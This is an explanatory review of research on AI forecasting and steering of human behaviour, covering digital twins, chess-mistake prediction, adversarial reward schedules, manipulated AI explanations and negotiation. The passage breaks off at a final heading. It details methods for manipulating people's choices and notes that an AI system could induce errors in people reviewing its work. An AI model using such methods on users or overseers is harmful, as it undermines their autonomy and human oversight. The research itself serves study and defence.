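One ambitious way to forecast what individuals will do is to build digital twins of them. Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and views on topics such as race and policing. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and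 circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To make each twin, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview transcript. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched the person's answers on the General Social Survey.

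| Basis for the forecast | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and other basic facts | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview plus the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on basic facts about a person were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while the interview added about ten points. Sometimes the transcript contained the answer, and sometimes the model could infer it. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so less than half an hour of conversation provided most of the benefit.

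People don't always answer the same question the same way, so we shouldn't expect any forecaster to match them perfectly. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people match their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a normalised accuracy of 0.83 for the interview twins in an earlier version of the study. The newer model's accuracy of 69.4%, divided by people's self-consistency of 79.5%, gives about 0.87. Three of the study's researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

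A second project, Twin-2K-500, used questionnaires instead of interviews. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins built from these answers were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers.

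Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then put the same twins through a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely participants were to apply for a certain job or share a certain article. For each outcome, the researchers measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the people's, and 0 would mean that the twins' answers wouldn't help predict who would answer higher than whom. The average was 0.20, which means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people (0.20 squared). Replacing the underlying model with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't fix this.

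### How 0.87 and 0.20 can both be true

Suppose 80% of a phone company's customers would answer yes to a question. A program that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time without using any information about individual customers. If customers repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the program's normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89, which is higher than the figure for the interview twins.

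Among 1,000 of these customers, 200 would say no, and a second program tries to pick them out. It predicts "no" for 200 people and is right about 100 of them, but it predicts "yes" for the other 100 refusers. It therefore makes 200 errors, as many as the first program, so both have the same accuracy and the same normalised accuracy. But the correlation between the second program's forecasts and the real answers is about 0.38, while the first program's forecasts never vary and so can't correlate with anything. The second program would be far more useful to a company, because half of the people it flags would refuse, compared with one in eight of the rest.

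The way researchers calculate a correlation also matters. If they compare one person's answers with the twin's across many questions, the twin can do well just by knowing which questions usually get high answers. Most people agree strongly that children should be safe and much less that they enjoy paperwork, so a twin that knows this will look like a good copy of almost anyone. Peng and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing people on one question at a time. This is the relevant test for predicting which customer will leave.

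The mega-study also measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that said 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. Twins with the full record averaged 0.748, slightly better than twins given only basic facts about the person (0.746) or a model given no personal information (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) split each answer in four public datasets into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets. When the same people answered the same questions again weeks later, 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted, so the deviations weren't just noise. But nearly all of that persistent part was specific to the question. People differ more in particular tastes,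 such as liking jazz or hating coriander, than in general traits such as agreeableness, and a description of someone's personality does little to predict those tastes. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part.

Ahn and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same Twin-2K-500 records, letting it learn from other people's answers to each question. It explained about 15% of the variation in people's deviations, against 5% for the language model. The comparison is uneven because the language model saw nobody's answers to those questions. Still, the result suggests that a firm with thousands of past customers might learn more from their records than from asking a chatbot to impersonate one of them.

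This criticism applies less to the interview twins than to most others, because they clearly beat guessing the most common answer. A fairer measure than normalised accuracy is how much of the gap a method closes between the accuracy of that guess and the person's own consistency in answering the survey. Basic facts about the person close 5% of the gap, a two-hour interview about their life closes half, and the interview plus survey answers close about two thirds.

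### Crowds well, individuals unevenly

Forecasts for groups are better, especially on familiar subjects. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time on opinion surveys of a kind it had trained on, with a forecast of no difference counted as half right. On new questions from the same kinds of survey, about 4.5% of its forecast answers would have to change to match the real spread of answers, compared with 5.6% if the national figures were used instead. So the system captured group differences, but much of its success came from the groups' similarity to the country as a whole.

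Forecasts can be poor even for groups when the subject is unfamiliar. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking around ten people would give a similarly accurate average. Models also tend to exaggerate how strongly people react. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both the participants and their twins. The twins' responses largely preserved the order of the effects by size, but the effects were typically about five times too large. A firm using twins to choose between two advertisements might well pick the right one and still badly overestimate the extra sales.

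The accuracy of forecasts for individuals varies with the question, the data and the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.59, about three times the mega-study's. These twins answered withheld questions from the same survey they were built from, which is probably much easier than answering questions from a new study. Ahn and colleagues found that a language model captured far more of what was distinctive about people's answers to questions about support for policies than to other questions. That may not hold generally, because twins in the mega-study did worse on political questions than on others. The mega-study's twins also tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

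Ordinary online writing seems to reveal less about a person than an interview does. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's social-media posts and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the posts' author. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more posts didn't reliably help. Forecasts were worst for people with unusually high or low scores. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

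For anyone worried about manipulation, the most important gap is between what people say and what they do. In the economic games, where participants decided how much real money to share or risk, the interview didn't improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with only basic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so they were consistent enough for better predictions to be possible.

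Park and colleagues trace this to the twins acting too much like people who calculate how to earn the most. Peng and colleagues found other forms of this fault. Their twins knew facts that the people they modelled didn't, showed better judgement with numbers, and ignored an irrelevant extra option that sways real shoppers. A twin of the customer who keeps forgetting to cancel her television package might therefore cancel it on time.

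## Can AI predict people's mistakes?

A digital twin (an AI simulation of a particular person) that cancels its television package on time can't help identify the customers who will forget. Researchers have made the most progress in predicting mistakes in chess. Their models forecast fairly accurately how often players of a given strength will make mistakes, but they often fail to predict the specific mistake. The position on the board also seems to affect the chance of a mistake more than who is playing.

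### Why researchers use chess

Chess sites record every move of millions of games, along with each player's rating (a number that summarises past results) and often the time left on the clock. Chess also has an unusually clear standard for a bad decision, because engines (programs that play far better than any human) can compare the move someone made with the alternatives. Under a common rule, a move is a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

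A chess engine's estimate can still be wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoids estimates by studying only positions with six pieces or fewer. Computers have solved these positions by working backwards from the possible endings, so researchers can look up the result that perfect play guarantees. A blunder is a move that makes the guaranteed result worse, such as one that turns a certain win into a draw. The study used 24.6 million decisions where a blunder was possible, taken from about 200 million amateur games on one server.

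### Best moves and likely moves

Chess engines are good at judging people's mistakes but bad at predicting them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network with a design borrowed from the engine AlphaZero but trained to predict the move a person actually made instead of the best move. The engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero matched people's moves at most 46% of the time, whatever the players' level. Maia matched 46% at worst, when a version trained on strong amateurs predicted the moves of much weaker ones, and over 52% at best.

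*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicted the human player's move in 57.1% of 884,049 chess positions. The best earlier model, which is more than four times as large, scored 55.9%, and the original Maia scored 51.6%. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, scored 53.7%. Even an ideal model would still make many errors, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

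Maia-3 and its predecessor Maia-2 take the players' ratings as an input, and changing the ratings can change the predicted move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for a low-rated player and the engine's best move for a high-rated one.

### Why blunders go missing

*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a smaller model that also receives the last 20 moves and the state of the clock. It matched the human's move in 55.23% of 1.1 million test positions from slower games, compared with 47.61% for a version without the two extra inputs. The move history accounted for about two thirds of the gain. However, Otter systematically underpredicts blunders. Kumar S explains that blunders are rare, so they have little effect on training, and that a model which predicts the most common human move will always miss the unusual ones.

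A model can learn exactly how often people make a mistake and still never predict it. Suppose that in some chess position 60% of players choose one sound move, 25% choose another and 15% blunder. A model that always outputs the most likely move will predict the first sound move every time.

Learning the odds is also harder for rare events, because getting them wrong barely raises a model's penalty in training. If players blunder 2% of the time and a model forecasts 1%, its average logarithmic penalty is 0.102, compared with 0.098 for a correct forecast. This small difference gives little signal for correcting the model, even though it predicts half as many blunders as really happen.

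Developers can avoid the first problem by choosing each move at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one. The simulated player then sometimes blunders, and researchers can compare its blunder rate with that of real players.

### What the clock does

The 57.1% figure for Maia-3 leaves out the moments when people play worst. Its training and test data exclude every position after a player first dropped below 30 seconds on the clock, because hurried moves are noisier.

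Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept those positions in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two almost identical models but gave only one the time limit, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves. Across all test positions, the timing information raised accuracy in predicting moves only from 55.5% to 56.2%. When the player had less than 5% of the starting time left, it raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

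The more revealing test used 183,426 positions in which a real player was short of time. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each model and used Stockfish to identify the blunders. They then reran the clock-aware model on the same positions with a false clock showing that the player had plenty of time.

| Source of the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The people who played those positions | 11.6% |
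| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware model with a comfortable clock | 9.0% |

The model with the real clock blundered almost exactly as often as people did. Changing its clock input to show plenty of time removed about a fifth of its blunders, so most of them came from something else, such as the difficulty of the boards or the strength of the players. The experiment didn't change how long anyone had to think, so it measures what the model learned about hurried players, which may differ from what those players would have done with another minute. The blunder figures also come from a single training run of each model. A model could reach a blunder rate of 11.4% by erring on the wrong boards, though this one also matched 59% of the moves people made in severe time trouble.

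### Hard positions and weak players

Anderson and colleagues asked which is the best guide to whether someone will blunder: the difficulty of the position, the player's skill or the time remaining. They measured difficulty very simply, as the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them throw away the win, the share is 50%. They call this number the blunder potential, written β, and a short formula roughly fits how often people go wrong:

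blunder rate ≈ β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given safe move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for strong tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

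Strong players do far better than amateurs in any given row, but worse in a dangerous position than amateurs do in a safe one. In the recorded games, too, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

To compare the three predictors, Anderson and colleagues built a test in which half of the decisions were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. The blunder potential alone scored 73%, and adding details about the opponent's possible replies raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone scored 55% and the time remaining scored 53%, and adding both to the measures of difficulty didn't improve the score.

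Part of this is arithmetic, since even a player choosing moves at random would blunder more often when more of the available moves were blunders. The test also mixed very safe and very dangerous positions, where skill could make little difference. When the researchers compared players facing the same position, using 25 common positions, a player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy and time with 54%. Skill therefore matters a good deal when people face the same problem. In a few common positions, though, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers found no strategic reason for this.

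In games where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate barely changed with the time remaining unless a player had less than about ten seconds left. Much larger differences in thinking time probably matter more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares fast and slow games in which the engine started without one of its rooks. The engine performed at a rating of 2909 in games of about three minutes a side, but at only 2321 when players had 90 minutes. The project attributes the gap to people playing better with more time, although there were only 31 slow games and the opponents in them were weaker.

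People who are good at chess are not especially good at predicting where others will make mistakes. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 visitors from chess forums pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks, and asked in which position the player had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time and the model 79%. The researchers connect their results with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character when the situation explains it better.

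### Recognising a player

Individual chess players can still be recognised from their moves. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained a separate model for each of 400 players and used the models to identify who had played a given set of games. With all the moves from 100 games, the method identified the right player 98.3% of the time. With ten games, and without the first 15 moves by each side, it was right 11% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Players also blunder in their own ways, which their own models partly reproduce.

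Identifying someone is much easier than predicting their next move. In the same study, a player's own model was only 4 to 5% more accurate on that player's moves than on other people's. Small tendencies add up over the thousands of moves in 100 games, so they can identify a player even though they barely help predict any single move.

The openings that chess players learn by heart reveal a lot about who is playing. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any games they had played against each other. He then had the models play one another. Of the 40,320 possible ways to match the eight models with the eight names, the correct match gave openings closest to those in the players' real games against each other. The same method barely improved the forecast of who would win.

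### Mistakes outside chess

Most activities have no complete table of right answers, and there is less evidence on whether AI can predict people's mistakes in them. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers read code and answered questions, often about what it would output. Centaur's average penalty was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama, the model it was built from (lower is better). Centaur did better than Llama in seven of the nine studies, even though it wasn't trained on any studies of programming.

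Three of the nine studies tested "atoms of confusion", small patterns of code that people reliably misread. In C, for example, the number 013 means eleven. Centaur clearly beat Llama on only one of these three studies, so its advantage was least dependable on material chosen to mislead people. This is a reason to be cautious about using such a model to find mistakes, though the models were predicting all of the programmers' answers, both right and wrong.

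People's wrong answers often follow a pattern. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's errors on ARC, a set of puzzles where the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Some people coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The researchers wrote each correct rule as a short program and had a language model look for small edits that would reproduce a person's wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the wrong answers, with fewer than three lines edited on average. But the search started from the wrong answer, so it explains errors after they happen and doesn't predict them.

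LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from those of language models. Given one of each, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the models that solved more puzzles than people do, accuracy was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than chance. Even so, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles, so a developer can't predict which questions people will get wrong just by checking which ones the AI gets wrong.

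*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when people try to recognize distorted pictures, the pattern of their errors depends much more on how hard the picture is to make out than on the kind of distortion.

Chess is a poor model for some everyday mistakes. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes doing the wrong thing from failing to do something necessary. A chess player has to move on every turn, so the mistakes in chess data are almost all wrong actions. Forgetting to cancel a contract is a failure to act, and the chess results don't show how well a model could predict such failures.

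### Causing mistakes and preventing them

If errors depend largely on the situation, someone who controls the situation can cause them without knowing much about the person. Leela Chess Zero does this when it plays at a handicap. According to the free chess site Lichess, the engine avoids exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens its position, because the resulting complications often help it later against humans. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, writes that keeping up the tension in these games matters much more than playing the best moves. By his figures, Leela scored 92% over 1,123 games against opponents with an average rating of 2389, despite starting without a knight. In the forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one opponent writes "I just keep blundering" and compares playing Leela to playing chess while tired.

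Leela's method works on human players in general and doesn't need a profile of the opponent. An AI has also led people to make errors in a laboratory task by arranging the order of the trials. People who review an AI system's work could be led into errors in the same way if the system influences what they see and how quickly they must decide.

A tutor or assistant can use the same knowledge to protect people. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess assistant that steps in only occasionally. It uses a model trained on 256 million positions to predict how players at each rating move and how their games usually end. For each possible move, the assistant estimates the result if that move is played and the person then continues alone, and subtracts the result expected without any help. It steps in where the difference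 is largest.

This often means not recommending the engine's top move. Suppose the best move wins with perfect play, but the follow-up is so difficult that this player would win only 40% of the time. A quieter move that gives the player a 55% chance is better advice. In a trial with 20 players and 600 games, this help significantly improved the results of weak and middling players. Strong players did about as well with it as with moves from Stockfish. Like Leela, the assistant chooses objectively worse moves based on how well a human will handle what follows, but it looks for positions the human can cope with rather than ones they will mishandle.

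## How can a model of a person be used to steer that person?

The chess assistant combines a model that predicts a player's moves with a calculation of which advice will work out best for that player. The same method can push people towards a choice that somebody else has picked. A developer trains a behavioural model on records of people's choices, then uses a second program to test a huge number of actions on the model and find the ones that produce the desired response. In a simple laboratory game, this shifted choices between two options from an even split to 70% for one of them. The method depends on conditions that are much less common outside the laboratory.

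A phone company could test call scripts on a simulated customer. Making half a million real calls with random scripts would be slow and expensive, but a simulated customer answers instantly and doesn't complain.

### Training against a simulated person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built such systems for three games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020). They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, using the same logarithmic penalty as Centaur. After each trial, the network takes in what the person chose and what happened, updates a summary of the person's history (three to ten numbers, depending on the game) and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

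They then froze this network and trained a second one against it by reinforcement learning. They call the second network the adversary. On each trial, the adversary receives the summary and decides what the simulated person will experience next, for example whether a choice will pay off. The simulated person responds, and the adversary gets a score. Its training objective is:

maximise E[g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T], within the rules of the game

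Here g₁ is the adversary's score on the first trial, T is the number of trials, and E means the average over many simulated games. If the aim is to make someone choose the left-hand option, the score is 1 on each trial where they choose it and 0 otherwise. Because the objective adds up the scores from all trials, the adversary can learn to accept lower scores early if this leads to a higher total.

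In the test with real people, the first network no longer makes choices. It only updates the summary with the person's choices, and the adversary acts on that summary.

### Three games

In the two-option game, a participant chooses between two squares 100 times and sees after each choice whether they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would pay, and it must put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game. Someone who knew this would have no reason to prefer either square. The 157 participants chose the square the adversary was steering them toward 70% of the time.

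The adversary could steer participants because they see only the result of the square they click. If someone has a 90% chance of clicking the target next, they have only a 10% chance of finding a reward on the other square. The adversary uses its predictions to identify such moments. If it could place all 25 of the other square's rewards at these moments, the participant would find two or three of them, compared with about twelve if it placed them when the participant was equally likely to click either square.

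The adversary used other tactics in simulated games. It often started with a run of rewards on the target, then gave fewer once the habit had formed, which saved some for later. If the simulated person switched to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated person tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed rewards on the other square just after each of those tries, when they would go uncollected.

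The second game tests self-control. Over 350 trials, participants press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears 10% of the time. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It had learned from 770 earlier players and received no information about the person playing. Its 139 participants still made more errors, 11.7 on average compared with 9.5 when the order was random, though the effect is small. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but didn't bunch them all there, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert.

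The third game is about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and hands any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount handed over, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions that differed only in how they were scored:

profit version: g = 3 × investment − repayment, in every round

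fair version: g = 0 until the last round, then −|trustee's total − investor's total|

The profit version repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When a cautious investor handed over only about a fifth of the money, the profit version returned up to 75% of the tripled sum in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than both the fair version and a trustee that made random repayments.

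The fair version left a smaller gap between the two players than either of the others. When the investor handed over 10 units, which became 30, it returned about 30% of them, so each player finished the round with around 20. If the investor hands over less than 5 units, no repayment can make the round equal, because the investor has kept more than half of the total. With cautious investors, the fair version therefore also began with generous repayments. Those investors would have had trouble telling from the opening rounds which version they were facing.

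### Why people were harder to steer than the simulation

In the two-option game, the adversary got simulated people to choose the target option 76.4% of the time, but real people only 70% of the time. An adversary with no effect would score 50%. Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on Q-learning, a simple program that estimates the reward from each option and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The table compares the results.

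| Adversary trained against | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Network imitating people | 157 new people | 70% |
| Network imitating Q-learning | The same network | 73.8% |
| Network imitating Q-learning | Q-learning itself | 73.4% |
| Network imitating people | Network imitating Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Network imitating Q-learning | Network imitating people | 58.1% |

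The adversary trained on the imitation of Q-learning worked almost as well against the real program, which is simple enough for a network to copy closely. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested each adversary on the wrong kind of player, most of the effect disappeared (last two rows), so the adversaries' success depended on an accurate model of whoever was playing. They ran this test only in simulation, not on real people.

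The paper suggests that the shortfall with people arose partly because the training data came from a different group of participants than the test data. It also discusses a more general risk, known as covariate shift, that a model will be used in situations that differ from those in its training data. The network was trained on records of people playing when nobody was steering them, but the adversary pushed the game into situations that were rare in those records, where the network's predictions could be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem, but they didn't measure how much of the shortfall it caused.

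A phone company would face the same problem if its records covered only discounts of 5% to 20%, and customers were more likely to stay when the discount was larger. A model might extend that trend to a 60% discount, when in reality many customers would wonder what was wrong with the service. A program searching for the best offer would choose the 60% discount because the model forecasts that it would keep the most customers.

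Searching for the best action also produces disappointing results when the model is right on average. Suppose a company has 100 scripts that would each keep 30% of customers, and the model's estimates are typically off by about 4 points in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be about 40%, for the script the model overrates most. The company will choose that script and keep 30% of customers.

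*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes tiny image changes that researchers had designed to make neural networks mislabel the images. Given two labels to choose from, a network picked the one the change was meant to produce 85.3% of the time. People picked it 52% of the time, a reliable but very small effect.

A developer could use a language model as the simulated person instead of collecting data, but such simulations are often inaccurate. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares them with published experiments. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one, and 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. In one experiment, people's choices reversed when the same outcomes were described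 as losses instead of gains, while the language models often preferred the certain option under both descriptions. A system trained to steer those language models would learn that the wording hardly matters, and so miss a way to steer people.

### Collecting better data

Simulations can match people closely if the training data cover enough different situations. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the two-step method to encourage cooperation. In the game, four people share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, so the pool lasts if people return enough.

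The researchers recorded several hundred games under many rules for sharing out the units, and trained networks to play as the people had. They then trained an AI manager on these simulated players to maximise the total amount that the players kept. With real players, the total was about 150% higher than under the best of three rules that the researchers had written themselves. The simulated players behaved almost exactly like real ones, and correctly predicted the results of a rule that was not in their training data.

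The team then added 453 more groups to the data, trained new simulated players and built a new manager. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, on an earlier project of theirs, describes the same cycle of imitating people, training against the imitations, testing on new people and using the results to start again. Repeating the cycle reduces covariate shift, because the new records show how people react to being steered.

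Koster and colleagues also studied what the AI manager had learned and wrote a simple rule that behaves similarly. The rule divides the units equally when the pool is nearly full, and otherwise gives more to those who returned more in the previous round. It did about as well as the first AI manager. Players' totals were slightly lower than under the second, but more equal. Players judged the rule fairer and easier to understand. In this game, the opaque system was useful mainly for finding a policy that people could apply openly.

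### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-option game comes from a competition in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*) invited researchers to design reward schedules that would make people prefer one option, with 25 rewards on each. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than the simple psychological principles behind "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented). Entrants could fix their schedule in advance or submit a program that adapted to each click. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, so nobody can find the best one by testing them on people.

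Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches on a simulated Q-learner. A simple schedule, based on the idea that first impressions count, put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last. With it, the learner chose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised with the correct model raised this to 64%, and an adaptive one raised it to 70%. Schedules optimised with the wrong model did worse than the simple one, at 53% and 52%.

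The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 online workers. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule used a mathematical model called CATIE, which combines tendencies such as following trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. This schedule steered people significantly better than schedules built on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

That ranking must refer to schedules fixed in advance, because an adaptive program with no mathematical model of choice beat every entry. *Behind RaCaS*, by the team that wrote the program, describes how they got the idea. While testing their fixed schedules on colleagues, they kept hearing remarks such as "I think I've figured out the logic". They concluded that people like to feel they understand a pattern, and built a program to supply a pattern they could understand.

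*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) explains how the program, RaCaS (short for "regularity as carrot and stick"), works. At first, it rewards every second click on the target. From the 12th trial it rewards every third click, and by the 41st every fifth, after which the rewards become more frequent again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only once they have settled on the target again. The program places the other option's rewards only on trials when the target is also rewarded, or at the very end. Someone following the pattern will be clicking on the target on those trials and won't see them.

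The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. When they tried the other option, they often found nothing, which seemed to confirm that it was worse. They won about 25 of the 50 available cents, no more than they would have won by clicking at random. Those who divided their clicks fairly evenly won 28 cents on average, and the rest won 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues don't know why regularity attracts people. It may, for instance, give a sense of control or reduce the feeling of risk.

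The competition did not show that mathematical models work better than psychological principles. A model produced the winning fixed schedule, but *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's own fixed schedule, built on principles, got about 64% and was not significantly behind. The best adaptive entry was built on a principle, but Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary later got almost the same result with a model, in a game with the same rules and pay. Adapting to each person seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the method came from a model or a principle. The two approaches also overlap, since CATIE is a mathematical description of psychological tendencies.

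The main difference for misuse is how much human work each method needs. RaCaS relied on people noticing something about one game, while Dezfouli and colleagues used essentially the same procedure for three different games and found the tactics through training.

### Steering a decision through its explanation

The same method can influence decisions that people make at work with advice from software. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked online participants to make four kinds of judgement, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An AI system gave a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each fact, such as the defendant's age or criminal record, counted for or against it.

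Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small network for each task to predict them, with accuracy between 65% and 79%. They then adjusted the numbers in the explanations of an AI system's recommendations until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The recommendations stayed the same, and the altered explanations still had to support them. Li and Yin didn't need access to the AI system.

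In one experiment, Li and Yin tried to steer people toward biased decisions, for example against Black defendants. They measured unfairness in two ways on each of the four tasks, and it rose significantly in three of the eight comparisons and marginally in a fourth. In another experiment, they tried to steer people toward the decision most likely to be correct, and the new explanations significantly improved people's accuracy on three of the four tasks.

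Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. This suggests that they didn't notice anything odd, although someone could feel uneasy about an explanation without rating it lower. The network was only modestly accurate and predicted how people in general respond, without a profile of the individual, but it was still enough to change some decisions.

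### From games to ordinary life

The people who clicked on squares learned everything they knew about the game from the software. It controlled every outcome, and they made 100 choices in a row, each worth at most a cent. A customer considering a phone contract can look up other prices, ask a friend or hang up, and the company may speak to her only once or twice a year. An app that chooses what its users see next, hundreds of times a day, is more like the laboratory game, but they can still close it.

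Research on nudges also suggests caution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a pooled analysis that found the average nudge has an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a typical nudge is one small change among many other influences, while RaCaS controlled the whole situation. Its designers accept that the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, but they also think a better-tuned version would have a larger effect.

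People can also learn to resist. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that merges by nudging into another driver's lane because its model predicts that the driver will slow down. This works the first few times, but then the driver may start speeding up to block it. In tests with a drone (11 people) and a driving simulator (20 people), influence based on a fixed model of the person faded over repeated encounters. A system that kept updating its estimate of how the person was changing kept more of its influence. The studies were small, but they suggest that people's ability to adapt protects them less when the system adapts too.

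Steering can also grow stronger with experience. When Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row with their AI manager, the players' total rose from the first game to the third. The researchers had told these players the manager's goal, and the players benefited from cooperating. In the RaCaS game, the preference for the target grew during most of the session, even though it cost people money, because they couldn't see the rewards they were missing. The other drivers, by contrast, could see what the car was doing to them. People may resist most when they can see the harm, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

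A system can also steer people to improve its model of them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that choose actions to lead a person into situations where the person's next move reveals their goal. The method applies to opponents as well as partners. Similarly, a seller can mention a high price and watch how the buyer reacts, which can reveal roughly how much the buyer would pay.

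## Does modelling the other side help an AI in a negotiation?

A seller who knows how much a buyer would pay can ask for almost exactly that amount. In theory this knowledge is very valuable, and a little of it can help the buyer as well. But in tests during 2026, working out what the other side wanted seldom got language models a better deal. They did better by opening with a demanding price and conceding slowly, which takes little insight into the other party.

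### What a prediction is worth

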